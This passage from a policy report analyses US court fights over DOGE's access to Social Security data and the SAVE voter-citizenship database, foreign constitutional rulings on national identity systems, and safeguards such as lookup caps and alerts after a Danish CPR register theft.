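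The government argued that the Privacy Act lets an agency's employees see the records they need for their work, that the DOGE team members were SSA employees, and that the agency rather than a judge should decide which staff need which files. This argument fits the statute more naturally than any the government could make for SAVE, where a second agency receives the data. Someone looking for fraud or replacing old software may also need real records for some of the work.

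In June 2025 the Supreme Court suspended the injunction in an unsigned emergency order. The suspension covered the requirement that the team delete data it had already taken, according to thejackpot.blog's *‘Dangerous Power Grab’ as Supreme Court Sides With DOGE*. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, and the partisan site PoliticusUSA reports in *Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson Issues Must Read Dissent* that her two main objections were that the majority had departed from its own standards for a stay and was creating a grave privacy risk.

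The justices ruled on an incomplete record. The SSA began reviewing the team's conduct only in October 2025, and found that some of it might have broken the March 20 order. The agency told the Justice Department's lawyers on December 10, according to the department's court filing, quoted in emptywheel's *Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson Told You So, Social Security Edition*. Nobody can tell whether the Cloudflare links and the late searches of Numident would have changed the outcome in June, but they bear directly on whether the team could be trusted with the data.

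The government's appeal of the injunction was still before the Fourth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Maryland, when the unions' lawyer forwarded the corrected record in January 2026. All the orders described here were interim, so none decided whether DOGE's access was lawful.

### The June judgment against SAVE

An executive order of March 25, 2025, required agencies to give states a free way to check voters' citizenship. DHS and the SSA agreed on May 15 to link SAVE to Numident, and launched the new system a week later. DHS did not publish the notice required by the Privacy Act until October 31, more than five months late, and the SSA published its own on November 12. DHS put its changes into effect at once and scheduled the new disclosures for December 1, the last day for comments. Joffe-Block reports that the notices drew tens of thousands of negative comments and that the agencies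 did not change their plans.

The League of Women Voters and the Electronic Privacy Information Center asked for an emergency pause, but Sooknanan refused because they had not shown irreparable harm. By the time she ruled on the merits, Texas had canceled the registrations of some League members whom SAVE had failed to recognize as citizens.

Sooknanan's June judgment rested on three laws. On the confidentiality clause, she found that SAVE plainly disclosed Social Security numbers and related records. The government had not denied this, arguing only that the plaintiffs had no right to sue over the clause, so she treated the point as conceded. This part of the ruling is therefore a poor guide to how another court would decide after full argument.

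Sooknanan's Privacy Act reasoning is more useful for future cases. The SSA collected citizenship data to decide who could work and claim benefits. Checking voters is a different purpose, so she held that it could not be a routine use, whatever the agencies put in their notices. The government replied that federal agencies have long used Social Security numbers to identify people. Sooknanan answered that the test is why the SSA collected the record, which other agencies' practices don't show. The government also argued that the SSA doesn't "collect" the numbers because it issues them. She rejected that argument because the agency files each number with details the applicant supplied.

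She also held that the late notices broke the Privacy Act's advance-comment rule and that the agencies had acted arbitrarily, violating the Administrative Procedure Act. Because they skipped the comments, the agencies never considered people who had relied on the old arrangement. A naturalized citizen, for example, had little reason to update a Social Security file that had nothing to do with voting.

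Internal documents from July and September 2025 weakened the government's case. In them, DHS staff called the change "not in compliance" with the Privacy Act and warned that gaps in the Social Security data "could cause incomplete or false results". Sooknanan thought it evident that the agencies had also broken the act's accuracy rules, but did not base her judgment on that. She vacated the new system and both notices, and DHS switched off the new features.

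### The conflicting order from Florida

Two weeks later a judge in Florida ordered DHS to switch them back on for four states. Florida had sued in 2024 because the old SAVE could not answer most of the state's requests, and Iowa, Indiana and Ohio later joined the suit. Texas brought a similar suit. The government settled with the four states in November 2025, while the League's case was under way, and promised that SAVE would keep accepting Social Security numbers and bulk uploads. The Florida court kept the power to enforce the settlement, and on July 7, 2026, it did so over the government's objection.

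DHS then restored some of the new features for the four states and left them off for everyone else, according to the government's request to the Supreme Court, *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court* (Sauer, 2026). The League's side joined the Florida case and appealed to the Eleventh Circuit.

Sooknanan had anticipated this problem in June, when she questioned whether the government had acted in good faith by signing, in the middle of one lawsuit, a settlement in another that purported to bar the relief the plaintiffs wanted. However, the states in the Florida case had a real grievance that predated the new SAVE, so the settlement was not simply a device to defeat the League.

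Texas, which did not get an order like Florida's, joined the League's case as a defendant. The State of Texas (2026) argued there that federal law requires the sharing and that the state needs SAVE to meet its own duty to keep voter lists accurate.

### The government's case for the new SAVE

The government relies mainly on Section 1373 of the immigration laws, which Congress passed in 1996. One part requires DHS to respond when a state asks to verify the citizenship or immigration status of "any individual" for a lawful purpose. Sauer, the government's chief advocate before the Supreme Court, argued that a duty to do something includes permission to do it and to take the reasonable steps it requires. The old version of SAVE could not confirm the citizenship of most people born in the United States, because they have no immigration file. The government asked how DHS could verify "any individual"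 without Social Security records.

Two other parts of section 1373 bar officials from restricting the exchange of such information with DHS, "notwithstanding any other provision" of law. Congress uses that phrase to override conflicting statutes, and it wrote section 1373 after both the Privacy Act and the confidentiality clause. Sauer added that even if the clause did apply, it would not cover these records, because the SSA collects Social Security numbers under a law enacted long before October 1990.

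The practical argument was that the new SAVE is better than the old one. It confirms more people as citizens, and neither lower court found that the update had made it less accurate. It never gives a state a Social Security number the state did not already have. States made 59.7 million voter checks between January 2025 and April 2026, and the plaintiffs could name only four members, all in Texas, who had been asked to prove their citizenship.

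The comparison with the old system is sound for any single check but weaker for the whole electorate. The old system was too cumbersome for states to run their entire rolls through it, so most of the citizens it would have failed to confirm were never checked. The figure of four includes only the plaintiffs' own members. In April 2026 a government spokesman said that SAVE had flagged 21,000 voters. If at least 22% of them were citizens, as in the Bipartisan Policy Center's sample, SAVE would have flagged more than 4,600 citizens.

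Sooknanan's best argument on section 1373 draws on a trial program for checking new employees that the same 1996 law created. For that program, Congress allowed the SSA only to confirm or not confirm an employee's details, barred any other use of the data and set a four-year limit. Those restrictions would have been pointless if section 1373 already let the SSA share whatever it liked with DHS. She also read section 1373's ban on restricting exchanges as a limit on officials that does not itself give anyone power to disclose confidential records. The Justice Department's own lawyers had read it the same way in a 1999 opinion about census data.

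### The appeals and the Supreme Court's stay

On September 4, in *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026), a panel of the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to deny the government's request to suspend the June judgment. The majority ruled this way largely because the government had raised its main arguments about the confidentiality clause only after losing, and had then ignored Sooknanan's invitation to put them to her properly. It added that the late arguments did not look strong enough anyway. It did not review her Privacy Act rulings.

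Judge Gregory Katsas dissented. According to Sauer, Katsas thought that the new SAVE probably complied with the confidentiality clause, that the court should excuse the late arguments, and that Sooknanan's other grounds were unlikely to survive.

On September 25 the Supreme Court granted the stay in an unsigned opinion. The vote was 6–3, CBS News reported in *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database* (2026). The majority found that the case met all three requirements for a stay: a reasonable probability that four justices would want to hear the case, a fair prospect that the government would win, and a likelihood of irreparable harm without a stay.

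The six justices relied only on section 1373 in finding that the government would probably win. They reasoned that if Congress forbade officials to restrict exchanges with DHS, it must have authorized those exchanges. Otherwise an SSA official would have to violate either section 1373 or the Privacy Act, which Congress is unlikely to have wanted. They also held that the June judgment harmed the government by keeping it from using the tool it thought best for answering the states.

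Jackson dissented, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan. She argued that section 1373 stops officials from blocking an exchange but leaves in place restrictions that Congress wrote. The majority called this distinction illusory because a legal restriction has no effect until an official invokes it. Jackson also accused the majority of weighing only the harms to the government and ignoring those to lawful voters, as Stella (2026) reports in *Jackson blasts Supreme Court decision reviving Trump voter-purge database*.

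The majority's reading is plausible, since "notwithstanding" is a strong word. But the justices do not answer Sooknanan's point about the employment program in the body of the opinion, and that point is the hardest one for the government to explain. They also do not discuss there whether a full nine-digit Social Security number counts as information "regarding" citizenship.

The stay lasts until the D.C. Circuit decides the appeal and the Supreme Court resolves any request to review that decision. The Supreme Court's docket showed nothing further in late November. Because the stay suspends the judgment that conflicted with the Florida order, it also removes that conflict for now.

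The forecast is a strong sign of how these six justices would vote if the case came back, but it is narrower than the headlines suggest. The majority found that a special rule for citizenship and immigration information probably overrides the Privacy Act, not that checking voters is a routine use of Social Security data. An agency that wanted to pool tax or medical records for some other purpose could not easily rely on that rule. The stay also leaves open whether a second executive order, from March 2026, is legal. That order directs DHS to use SAVE and other federal data to compile a list of eligible citizen voters in each state, which would itself be a new identity register.

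### Who can sue over pooled data

Federal courts hear a case only if the plaintiff has suffered a concrete injury that the defendant caused. The government argued that moving Social Security data from one agency to another injures nobody, because traditional privacy wrongs involve exposure to the public. It added that Texas, not DHS, had canceled the voters' registrations.

Sooknanan accepted several kinds of injury, including the loss of privacy itself. The D.C. Circuit relied only on the harm to voters. The Supreme Court's majority thought the plaintiffs could probably sue, but the injury it pointed to came from a wrong answer about citizenship. A naturalized citizen in Louisiana had an outdated Social Security file and would probably have had to prove her citizenship again.

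This would leave a gap if higher courts go no further. When the government copies a whole register and makes no visible mistake with the data, most people in it can show a judge only that their records were copied. The alleged transfer of Numident to a DOGE-controlled cloud would be such a case. People in Numident would need the privacy theory, which neither higher court endorsed in the SAVE litigation.

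### The Justice Department and state voter rolls

Each U.S. state keeps its own voter roll. After an executive order, the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division demanded complete copies from all of them, including the personal details that states remove from public versions, and sued the states that refused. Common Cause, a voting rights group, challenged the demands as a policy of collecting, analyzing and distributing the data of millions of voters. Judge Sooknanan vacated the policy on October 9, 2026.

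The department appealed a week later and asked her to suspend the ruling during the appeal. Sooknanan (2026), in *Common Cause v. U.S. Department of Justice*, refused on November 2, so the October ruling remained in force at that point. Her refusal sets out the department's main arguments. The department said there was no single policy to vacate, only a series of separate letters that a court had grouped under one name. It said the letters determined nobody's rights because states could decline, and many did. It also relied on Title III of the Civil Rights Act of 1960, which lets the Attorney General demand voting records, and said that earlier letters had already described anomalies in the states' data.

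The department's own files undercut these arguments, which are reasonable in principle because the Administrative Procedure Act covers only final decisions and federal officials do have a role in enforcing voting law. The Civil Rights Division had named the policy and asked the department's legal advisers to approve it, and the advisers wrote that the letters were meant to "compel" states to hand over the lists. Title III also requires each demand to state its basis and purpose. Sooknanan held that the department could not use earlier letters that cited a different law to supply the missing statement.

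The Supreme Court's reading of section 1373 may not help the Justice Department much on appeal. That section concerns information about citizenship or immigration status exchanged with DHS, whereas the department demanded entire voter files for itself. The Court's reading could matter if the department passed those files to DHS for citizenship checks.

### Security and AI in the rulings

The rulings against the government depend on authority, purpose and notice, and the main evidence of harm is inaccurate data. Security plays little part in them. In the SAVE case, the plaintiffs cited the Privacy Act's security clause, and the service employees' union SEIU (2026) argued in a supporting brief that the government was not keeping the records secure. Sooknanan decided the case on other grounds and left the security claim open.

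Twenty-seven states had agreed to check their voter rolls through the new SAVE, which matters because the Danish theft began with one outside account that could search in bulk. A stolen state account would be much less useful than the Danish one, because a state gets back little beyond the details it submitted and a citizenship or death indicator. DHS is the more valuable target because it receives the full Social Security numbers.

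None of the holdings concerned AI. The Privacy Act's drafters worried that computers had "greatly magnified" the harm that record-keeping could do, and a judge could easily extend that concern to language models. But the act's consent rule would cover only some uses of AI, because it applies only when an agency discloses a record. An agency that ran a model over files it already lawfully held, to infer traits or rank people for investigation, would probably not be disclosing a record. It would still have to publish a notice of the new use and take comments, and a court could then review whether it had done so on time.

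## Constitutional rulings on national identity systems

The American judges mostly asked whether Congress had allowed agencies to pool data, while constitutional courts elsewhere have asked whether a legislature may set up a national identity system at all, and on what terms. Of the courts discussed here, only Jamaica's struck down a whole system for violating people's rights. The others let the state identify its residents but objected to particular choices, such as where it stored fingerprints, who could use the identity number and how long it kept logs.

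### The proportionality test

Most of these courts use a proportionality test to decide whether a law that limits a right is justified. The Privy Council's *Madhewoo v The State of Mauritius and another* (2016), a judgment by the London court that hears final appeals from Mauritius, sets out four questions:

1. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting the right?
2. Is the measure rationally connected to that aim?
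3. Could a less intrusive measure have achieved the aim?
4. Is the harm to the right out of proportion to the likely benefit?

Suppose a state plans to fingerprint all 30 million adults to stop people from drawing two pensions under different names. Stopping fraud is a legitimate aim, and fingerprints can reveal that one person has enrolled twice, so the plan passes the first two steps. It fails the third if fingerprinting only the two million people who claim a pension would work just as well. If no milder measure would work as well, the court still has to decide whether pension fraud is serious enough to justify putting everyone's fingerprints at risk.

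Governments rarely lose on whether an identity system has a legitimate aim. The most important question is whether a milder measure would be enough, and the outcome depends on how strictly a court applies that test. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C-61/22 / Judgment* (2024) quotes the EU version, under which a milder measure counts only if it would achieve the aim "in an equally effective manner". That helps the state, because an extra check nearly always adds something. Taiwan's judges instead asked the government for evidence that the extra check was needed.

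Courts usually also require a clear law stating what the data is for, which brings purpose limitation into constitutional law. The Dutch court that stopped SyRI, a welfare fraud detection system, weighed similar questions.

| Court and year | What the court rejected | What survived |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, 2005 | Fingerprinting as a condition of getting an ID card | The new card, without fingerprints |
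| France, 2012 | A central database of fingerprints and photos, police access to it, and an online signature function | A chip on the card holding two fingerprints and a photo |
| Mauritius, 2015 | Keeping fingerprints in the central register | Taking fingerprints and storing them on the card |
| India, 2018 | Private companies' use of Aadhaar, and five-year archives of authentication logs | The central database, and its use for welfare and tax |
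| Jamaica, 2019 | The whole law | Nothing |
| Kenya, 2020 | Collecting DNA and the location of people's homes | The rest of the system, once the state had made rules for it |
| Kenya, 2021 | Issuing cards without first assessing the risks to personal data | The underlying law |
| European Union, 2024 | The regulation, because lawmakers had used the wrong procedure | The requirement to put fingerprints on ID cards |

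### Taiwan's fingerprint rule

In 1997 Taiwan changed its household registration law to require anyone aged 14 or over to give fingerprints for the state's files before getting a new ID card. People could hardly refuse, because they needed the card to vote, get a passport, claim a labor pension and usually to open a bank account. Lai Ching-te, now Taiwan's president, and 84 other legislators challenged the rule. The Constitutional Court suspended it in June 2005, three weeks before the government was due to start issuing new cards, and struck it down that September. The cabinet defended the rule in court, although it had twice asked parliament to repeal it.

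The Taiwan Constitutional Court's *J.Y. Interpretation No. 603* (2005) held that the law was unconstitutional simply because it didn't say what the fingerprints were for. The judges then tested the purposes that the government offered in court, and rejected each one on the facts:

- Fingerprints could not help to expose forged or borrowed cards, because the new card had no space for them and the government had no plan to let anyone check against the database in real time. The card's other security features and its photo could do the job.
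- The government had no statistics on false applications. Since it was collecting fingerprints for the first time, officials would have to rely on older records anyway to establish whose fingerprints they were taking.
- The government also wanted to identify lost people with dementia and unclaimed bodies. It counted 2,796 such people in welfare institutions and about 200 unidentified bodies a year. Fingerprints taken from now on could not name people whose identity was already unknown.

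The judges accepted that fingerprints might help in future cases like these, but thought this benefit too small to justify exposing every citizen to the risk of "potential breaches of information". Taiwan had roughly 18 million people aged 14 or over, so the government's figures amounted to about one case for every 6,000 people it would have fingerprinted. The court treated the risk as a burden that the state imposes on everyone as soon as it collects the data, and didn't estimate how likely a breach was.

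The ruling allows a national fingerprint database only if a law states a specific and important purpose, bans every other use, and requires security measures that keep up with current technology. The government issued the new cards without fingerprints. It later planned a card with a chip but suspended that plan in January 2021 after critics raised security concerns.

### France's "file of honest people"

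France's parliament passed a law in 2012 creating one database of everyone who applied for a passport or ID card. It would have held names, addresses, height, eye color, a photo and two fingerprints. Officials issuing documents could have searched it by fingerprint. Investigators of certain crimes could have done the same with permission from a prosecutor or judge, as could anyone identifying disaster victims on a prosecutor's orders. Opponents called it the "file of honest people" because most police fingerprint files cover suspects and convicts.

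The two houses of parliament disagreed over how the database should work. The Senate wanted a "weak link" between fingerprints and names, in which each set of fingerprints would lead to a large group of people instead of one person. If 60 million people were divided at random into 100,000 groups of 600, someone applying for a passport in another person's name would have fingerprints from the wrong group 99,999 times out of 100,000, so the passport office would catch nearly all impostors. Police searching the database with a fingerprint from a crime scene would get 600 names. A report by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, argued that the state needed to identify fraudsters to deter them, and its committee restored the "strong link" of one set of fingerprints to one person.

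The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2012-652 DC* (2012) struck the database down. The court, which reviews French laws before they take effect, accepted that preventing document fraud is a legitimate aim but found the database disproportionate for four reasons taken together. It covered almost the entire French population. Fingerprints are especially sensitive because people leave them behind without knowing it. The design made it possible to identify an unknown person, although checking a document only requires confirming that its holder is who they claim to be. The law also allowed police to use the data for purposes unrelated to documents.

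The judges worried about how the state itself might use the database and did not discuss theft. They raised security only in relation to a different clause, which would have let people choose to use the card to identify themselves and sign documents online. The court rejected that clause because parliament had not specified what data the feature used or how the state would protect it. According to a law journal note, *Le Conseil constitutionnel censure le « fichier des gens honnêtes »* (2012), the court struck down nearly half of the law's provisions. It left the clause on the card's chip in place, but France introduced chip cards only in 2021, after EU law required them.

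The government returned to the idea in October 2016, when it created a database known as TES by decree rather than by law to store the details of about 60 million passport and ID card holders, including fingerprints and photos. The main change was that officials can look up a name and compare the fingerprints on file, but can't use a fingerprint to find a name. In 2018 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, dismissed the legal challenges. This was unsurprising, since the court had accepted a central passport database in 2011 and objected only to collecting eight fingerprints, which it thought excessive.

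TES formally meets the 2012 objections, but it holds the same kind of data about the same people. Government security experts who audited the system in early 2017 found that someone could technically misuse it to identify people despite the one-way link. The restriction is in the software that officials use, so it would not stop a thief who copied the files.

### Mauritius, from the central register to the card

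Mauritius introduced a compulsory smart ID card in 2013, with a maximum penalty of five years in prison for breaking the ID card law. The state kept fingerprints in its central register as well as on the card. Maharajah Madhewoo refused to apply and sued. In May 2015 the Supreme Court allowed the state to take fingerprints for the card, because the old cards had left the state open to identity fraud. It did not allow the state to keep the fingerprints in the register. An expert witness for Madhewoo had persuaded the judges that the data was not secure enough, and they also noted that no judge supervised its storage.

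This is the clearest case of a court rejecting central storage because of the risk of a breach. The government accepted the decision and changed the rules. It began deleting each person's fingerprints from the register after issuing the card, and kept only the fingerprint minutiae on the card's chip. By the time of the hearing, more than 850,000 people had applied for cards.

Madhewoo appealed against the rest of the scheme and lost. The Privy Council was reluctant to overrule a local court's view of what its own society needed. It also noted that if fingerprints were deleted, the state might fail to notice someone applying for a second card under another name.

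Madhewoo then complained to the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors a treaty on civil and political rights. The Committee can find that a state has broken the treaty but can't strike down a law. In March 2021 it found that storing his fingerprints, even just on a card, would violate his right to privacy. According to the Committee's *Mauritius* (2021), an expert had testified that someone with a cheap reader could copy the data without touching the card or alerting its holder. Mauritius did not explain how it would prevent such copying, or what would happen if a thief copied fingerprints from a lost card onto a forged one.

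The committee also found, in a passage quoted by the Mauritian campaign group Lalit, that once the central copies were deleted, officials could no longer compare applicants with earlier records, so the fingerprints did little to prevent fraud. Fingerprints on a card can still show that the person holding it is its owner, but only if officials have readers, and in 2016 the government said it had issued none. Mauritius lost in 2015 for keeping fingerprints centrally, and again in 2021 partly because the copies on the cards served no clear purpose without the central ones.

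Two members of the Human Rights Committee dissented. Power Law Africa's *Human Rights Committee finds Mauritian biometric identity scheme violates right to privacy* reports that one thought Madhewoo was not a victim because nobody had taken his fingerprints. The other, Gentian Zyberi, complained that the committee had not adequately explained why storing fingerprints on a card was arbitrary and had given states no guidance on how to do so properly. Zyberi's criticism is fair. The committee decided mainly on the government's silence, so its decision reveals little about how it would judge a well-protected card. Mauritius has since launched a new card, and its prime minister said the country had committed to independent security audits, according to Biometric Update's *Thales-led consortium wins Mauritius digital ID card and wallet contract*.

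### Fingerprints on European ID cards

The EU's highest court reached the opposite conclusion about fingerprints on cards. A 2019 regulation required every new national ID card in the EU to carry two fingerprints on its chip. A German citizen asked the city of Wiesbaden for a card without them, and a German court referred the dispute to the EU court.

The German judges had good reasons for doubt. The rule could affect 370 million people, and authorities detected 38,870 fraudulent cards between 2013 and 2017, with fewer each year as the period went on. That is about one detected fraudulent card for every 9,500 people affected over five years, though this excludes undetected forgeries.

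In March 2024 the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the requirement to include two fingerprints in identity cards. According to the court's *The mandatory insertion in identity cards of two fingerprints is compatible* (2024), the judges considered a photo alone less effective because age, illness or surgery can change a face. They also reasoned that preventing identity theft protects privacy, so privacy interests weighed both for and against the requirement. To assess the risk of misuse, they looked at who could access the data and what safeguards applied, such as the rule that only authorized staff may collect fingerprints.

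The court ruled the regulation invalid for an unrelated reason. Lawmakers had adopted it under the wrong treaty article, which let it pass without the unanimous vote of national governments that the correct article requires. To avoid disruption, the court kept it in force until the end of 2026 at the latest.

National governments adopted a replacement in June 2025 that kept the fingerprint requirement. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/1208* (2025) states in its preamble that it provides no legal basis for a central EU biometric database and leaves national databases to national law. Issuing offices may keep the fingerprints for up to 90 days after the card is issued, unless other laws require longer. Officials should normally check the face first and use the fingerprints only if doubt remains. In December 2024, the Wiesbaden court had ruled against the man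 who wanted a card without fingerprints because it considered itself bound by the Luxembourg judgment (heise online's *Wiesbaden Administrative Court*).

The French and EU rulings are compatible, because the French judges also let fingerprints stay on the card. They rejected a searchable database of everyone's fingerprints, which the EU judges were not asked about.

### India's limits on who may use Aadhaar

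On September 26, 2018, India's Supreme Court upheld most of the Aadhaar law by four votes to one, allowing the state to keep a central biometric database of almost the whole population. The majority accepted that the state could require Aadhaar for welfare payments and tax records, since removing duplicate and invented claimants helps subsidies reach the people entitled to them.

The majority did strike down the part of the law that let private companies ask for Aadhaar authentication under a contract with the customer. It also ended compulsory linking of Aadhaar to bank accounts and phone numbers.

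The court also ruled on authentication logs, which record each time someone proves their identity with Aadhaar. Even if the logs omit the purpose of each check, a series of checks by a hospital, a ration shop and an employer shows where someone goes and when. The rules let the authority archive these records for five years, but the court struck that down and set a limit of six months, which would leave a thief or a curious official with roughly a tenth of the records.

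The majority largely accepted the security assurances of the authority that runs Aadhaar. The authority's chief executive gave the judges a presentation on the encryption and the database's separation from the internet. The majority concluded that the central database held too little about each person for anyone to easily build a profile from it.

Justice D. Y. Chandrachud dissented and would have struck down the whole law, partly because the government had passed it as a money bill, which India's upper house cannot block, and he thought it plainly wasn't one. He also argued that a number shared between databases makes profiling possible whatever the central database contains, that people can't replace leaked biometrics, and that nobody's entitlement to food should depend on a probabilistic match. His account of profiling describes linkage better than the majority's, which considered only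 one database and not the others that could be joined to it.

India's Parliament reversed part of the Supreme Court's 2018 Aadhaar ruling within a year. A 2019 law let banks and phone companies use Aadhaar again if the customer agreed, and rules issued in January 2025 allowed more private organizations to apply for access. Customers can refuse in theory, but that may offer little protection if every bank makes Aadhaar the quickest way to open an account.

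### Jamaica's compulsory register

Jamaica's December 2017 law provided for a central databank of identity and biographical details and made it a crime not to register. Biometric Update's *Jamaica’s Constitutional Court strikes down national biometric system* reports that people would have needed an identity card to get government services, and that the government had not yet decided which biometrics to collect. Opposition politician Julian Robinson sued before the system began operating.

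On April 12, 2019, three judges of Jamaica's Supreme Court unanimously struck down the country's entire digital ID law. Chief Justice Bryan Sykes drew heavily on Chandrachud's dissent. Jamaicans for Justice's *NIDS struck down!* (2019) quotes his statement that what remained of the law without the unconstitutional parts "could not stand". According to Digital Watch's *Supreme Court declares Jamaica Digital ID unconstitutional*, the judges thought the system went beyond identifying people and could become a tool for surveillance.

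Jamaica's law was worse than India's in two ways. It backed registration with criminal penalties, and it left the choice of biometrics open, so the court could not weigh how intrusive they were. It was also easier to strike down because no one depended on the system yet, whereas India had already issued more than a billion numbers. In 2021, Jamaica passed a new law that makes registration voluntary.

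### Kenya and safeguards before launch

Kenya's courts focused more on the order in which the government acted than on the identity system itself. A 2018 amendment created a national database, and in 2019 officials registered tens of millions of people for a single number called Huduma Namba. The Nubian Rights Forum and other groups representing minorities who already struggled to get ID papers went to court because they feared that people without papers would be denied public services.

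On January 30, 2020, Kenya's High Court struck down the collection of DNA and home GPS coordinates for the national identity system as intrusive and unnecessary, but allowed the collection of fingerprints and other biometrics. The judges recognized that any large biometric database is a security risk and that Kenya had not yet implemented its newly passed data protection law. They allowed the project to continue on condition that the government first adopt proper rules for it.

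The government issued rules and started giving out cards in November 2020. In October 2021 another High Court judge quashed the rollout because the government had not carried out a data protection impact assessment, the written study of risks to people's data required by the new law. The government argued that it had collected the data before that law took effect. The judge applied the law anyway, reasoning that its purpose was to protect a constitutional right that already existed.

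Kenya's next government replaced Huduma Namba in 2023 with Maisha Namba, a number given at birth and used for life, along with a new chip card and a master population register. The High Court suspended the rollout twice, in December 2023 and July 2024, and lifted the suspension each time within a few months. These interim orders did not decide whether the system was lawful.

Requiring a state to assess risks beforehand makes it write down who could attack the system and how, although the requirement is easy to satisfy with paperwork and doesn't stop the state from building a central database. Taiwan's judges have since gone further and considered who oversees the data afterwards. Wu and Hetherington report in *Health data access partly unconstitutional* that the judges found research access to the national health insurance database partly unconstitutional because no independent body monitored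 the database's protection.

### Assumptions that AI has weakened

None of these rulings addressed attackers who use AI. Some of them rest on claims about what an attacker can't do, and those claims are the most likely to go out of date.

In the Mauritian case, the Privy Council recorded evidence that nobody could use the minutiae on a card to recreate a fingerprint image. Researchers had already shown by 2016 that this was possible, and a commercial matcher later accepted almost every fingerprint that Wijewardena and colleagues rebuilt from minutiae with a trained model. The mistake matters less because the 2015 ruling had already removed the central copies, so a thief has to get at the cards one by one. If the Mauritian court had accepted a central store of minutiae because of that evidence, one breach would have exposed usable fingerprints for the whole adult population.

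The Indian Supreme Court majority's view that the database contained too little to build a profile is also less convincing now, because language models can match records that share no common number and compile a file on each person for a few dollars. The six-month limit on logs remains more effective, because it reduces the data available to any searcher, however skilled. The majority also concentrated on the central database, but the Indian audit and the land-record frauds later exposed weaknesses outside it, where AI agents could speed up an attacker's search.

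AI strengthens the judges' case that a photo isn't enough on European identity cards, since morphing software can produce a picture that lets two people use one document. A fingerprint on the chip would expose the second person, provided somebody checks it. But issuing offices may keep fingerprints for up to 90 days, and in EDRi's *Mandatory fingerprints on IDs will be up for re-negotiation* (2024), the privacy group Digitalcourage objected that hackers could reach them there. A country that issued six million cards a year and always kept fingerprints for the full 90 days would hold about 1.5 million people's fingerprints at any moment. If they are spread over hundreds of offices, an attacker gets only a small share from each break-in, but AI makes it easier to attempt many break-ins.

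Taiwan's ruling depends least on the attacker's abilities, because the judges considered the risk of a breach without trying to measure it and required security to keep up with technology. They also thought that a photo and printed security features were enough to expose a false card. That is still reasonable at a counter, where a clerk can hold the card, but no longer for a remote check, where an impostor can send an edited image.

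Mexico is now building the kind of system that these courts examined. A July 2025 law adds fingerprints and a photo to the CURP, the population number that most residents already have, and makes the new version compulsory identification. Within months of the law's passage, an attacker used AI to break into nine Mexican government bodies. Anyone who challenges the law can cite that attack as evidence, which no earlier plaintiff could do.

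## Data-minimization safeguards and the evidence for each

Courts can limit what a state does with an identity register, but somebody has to build those limits into the system. Before the September theft, Denmark's written rules already allowed a private company to look up only people it had individually identified beforehand, yet one company's account returned 8.8 million records.

### A rule that the register did not enforce

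The Ministry of Social Affairs and the Interior's *Standard terms and conditions for CPR data deliveries from the Data Distributor* (2020) sets out the rules for companies that receive CPR data through the state's data service. An applicant states a purpose, and officials decide which people and details it requires. Constantin reports that the terms in force in 2026 still limited deliveries to data on people identified in advance.

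Danish officials have not publicly explained why the register returned results for the thief's lookups anyway. The most likely reason is that the 2020 terms leave most of the checking to the company. Each company has to appoint a security officer, who lists the authorized employees and reviews the company's searches at least every three months. A company whose software connects directly to the service usually gets one user profile, so the service logs the company and the person looked up, but not the employee who ran the search.

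Companies must identify people in advance, but the terms don't require them to send the register a list of names, so the register had nothing to compare a lookup with. It may have treated a valid CPR number as evidence that the company knew the person. According to Martin, the Danish data protection agency described the theft as a mass of automated searches for valid numbers. A program that guesses numbers would pass such a check every time it guessed right.

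A quarterly review is also too slow. The theft lasted ten days, so a review held once every 90 days had a one-in-nine chance of falling during it. The reviewer would have been one of the two people at Pays.

Denmark has separate terms for companies that look up one person at a time, set out in the Ministry of Social Affairs and the Interior's *Standard terms and conditions for access by private enterprises and individuals*. If Pays had that kind of account, the failure was much the same, because 16 lookups a second for ten days is not consistent with looking up one person at a time.

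The register could enforce the rule by requiring each company to submit a list of its customers and blocking searches for anyone else. A login stolen from a firm with 2,000 customers (an invented figure) would then expose 2,000 people. The rule would protect fewer people if the login came from a bank or phone company with a million customers, and B.T.'s *1039 virksomheder har fået indskærpet sikkerhed efter CPR-læk* (2026) reports that banks and phone companies are among the 1,039 with access.

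Those 1,039 also include law firms and trade unions, so the lists would show the state who has hired a lawyer or joined a union. But the state probably holds many such lists already, because companies can subscribe to updates about particular people and are notified automatically when one of them moves or changes their name (Jørgenssen, 2026, *Guide*). To send these updates, the register needs a list of the people each company follows, and it could use the same lists to refuse lookups of anyone else.

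Public authorities would need a different limit, because a hospital, for example, can't list next week's patients in advance. The Ministry of Social Affairs and the Interior's *Standard terms and conditions for CPR access on the Data Distributor* (2020) allows public authorities to retrieve whatever CPR information they require.

### What Denmark changed after each breach

Officials closed Pays's access after discovering the September theft. When the ministry announced the breach on October 5, Egelund said that work to prevent a repeat had already begun and that she had ordered a security review of the whole system (B.T.'s *Uvedkommende har fået adgang til 8,8 millioner CPR-numre* (2026)). The most important change was the new monitoring of lookups.

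The ministry also wrote to all 1,039 companies on October 9, reminding them to have a security officer and to keep checking which employees could see CPR data. These self-checks had already failed to stop the theft, so the letter probably did less than the monitoring.

After the November breach, which the ministry says the monitoring stopped, Egelund promised to modernize the system and tighten access requirements. The review she ordered in October should finish before Christmas, according to Jyllands-Posten. Neither announcement included a plan to block register lookups of people a company has not named.

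### Caps and alerts

A cap stops an account after a set number of lookups, while an alert notifies someone that an account is behaving oddly. The two Danish breaches support the use of alerts, but the evidence is a single before-and-after comparison, and the explanation comes from the ministry that runs the register. In a second case, Estonia's photo theft, a rise in queries exposed the hacker, but the state took five more days to close the service.

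Denmark could have capped lookups without writing new rules, because the 2020 terms allow the register to demand payment in advance. If Pays had prepaid for 1,000 lookups, the thief would have used up the balance in about a minute.

If each account were capped at 1,000 lookups a day, making 14 million lookups through one account would take 38 years. A thief with 100 stolen accounts would need 140 days, and one with the accounts of all 1,039 companies would need two weeks. AI agents make collecting that many accounts more plausible, so the register also needs an alert on total traffic across all companies. The register should count lookups by account rather than by internet address, because the Estonian hacker used thousands of addresses.

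Search caps place little burden on small firms, but some large users have legitimate reasons to search in bulk, such as an insurer updating every customer's address once a year. These users would need exemptions, and thieves would look for the exempt accounts.

### Records and details that a search cannot reach

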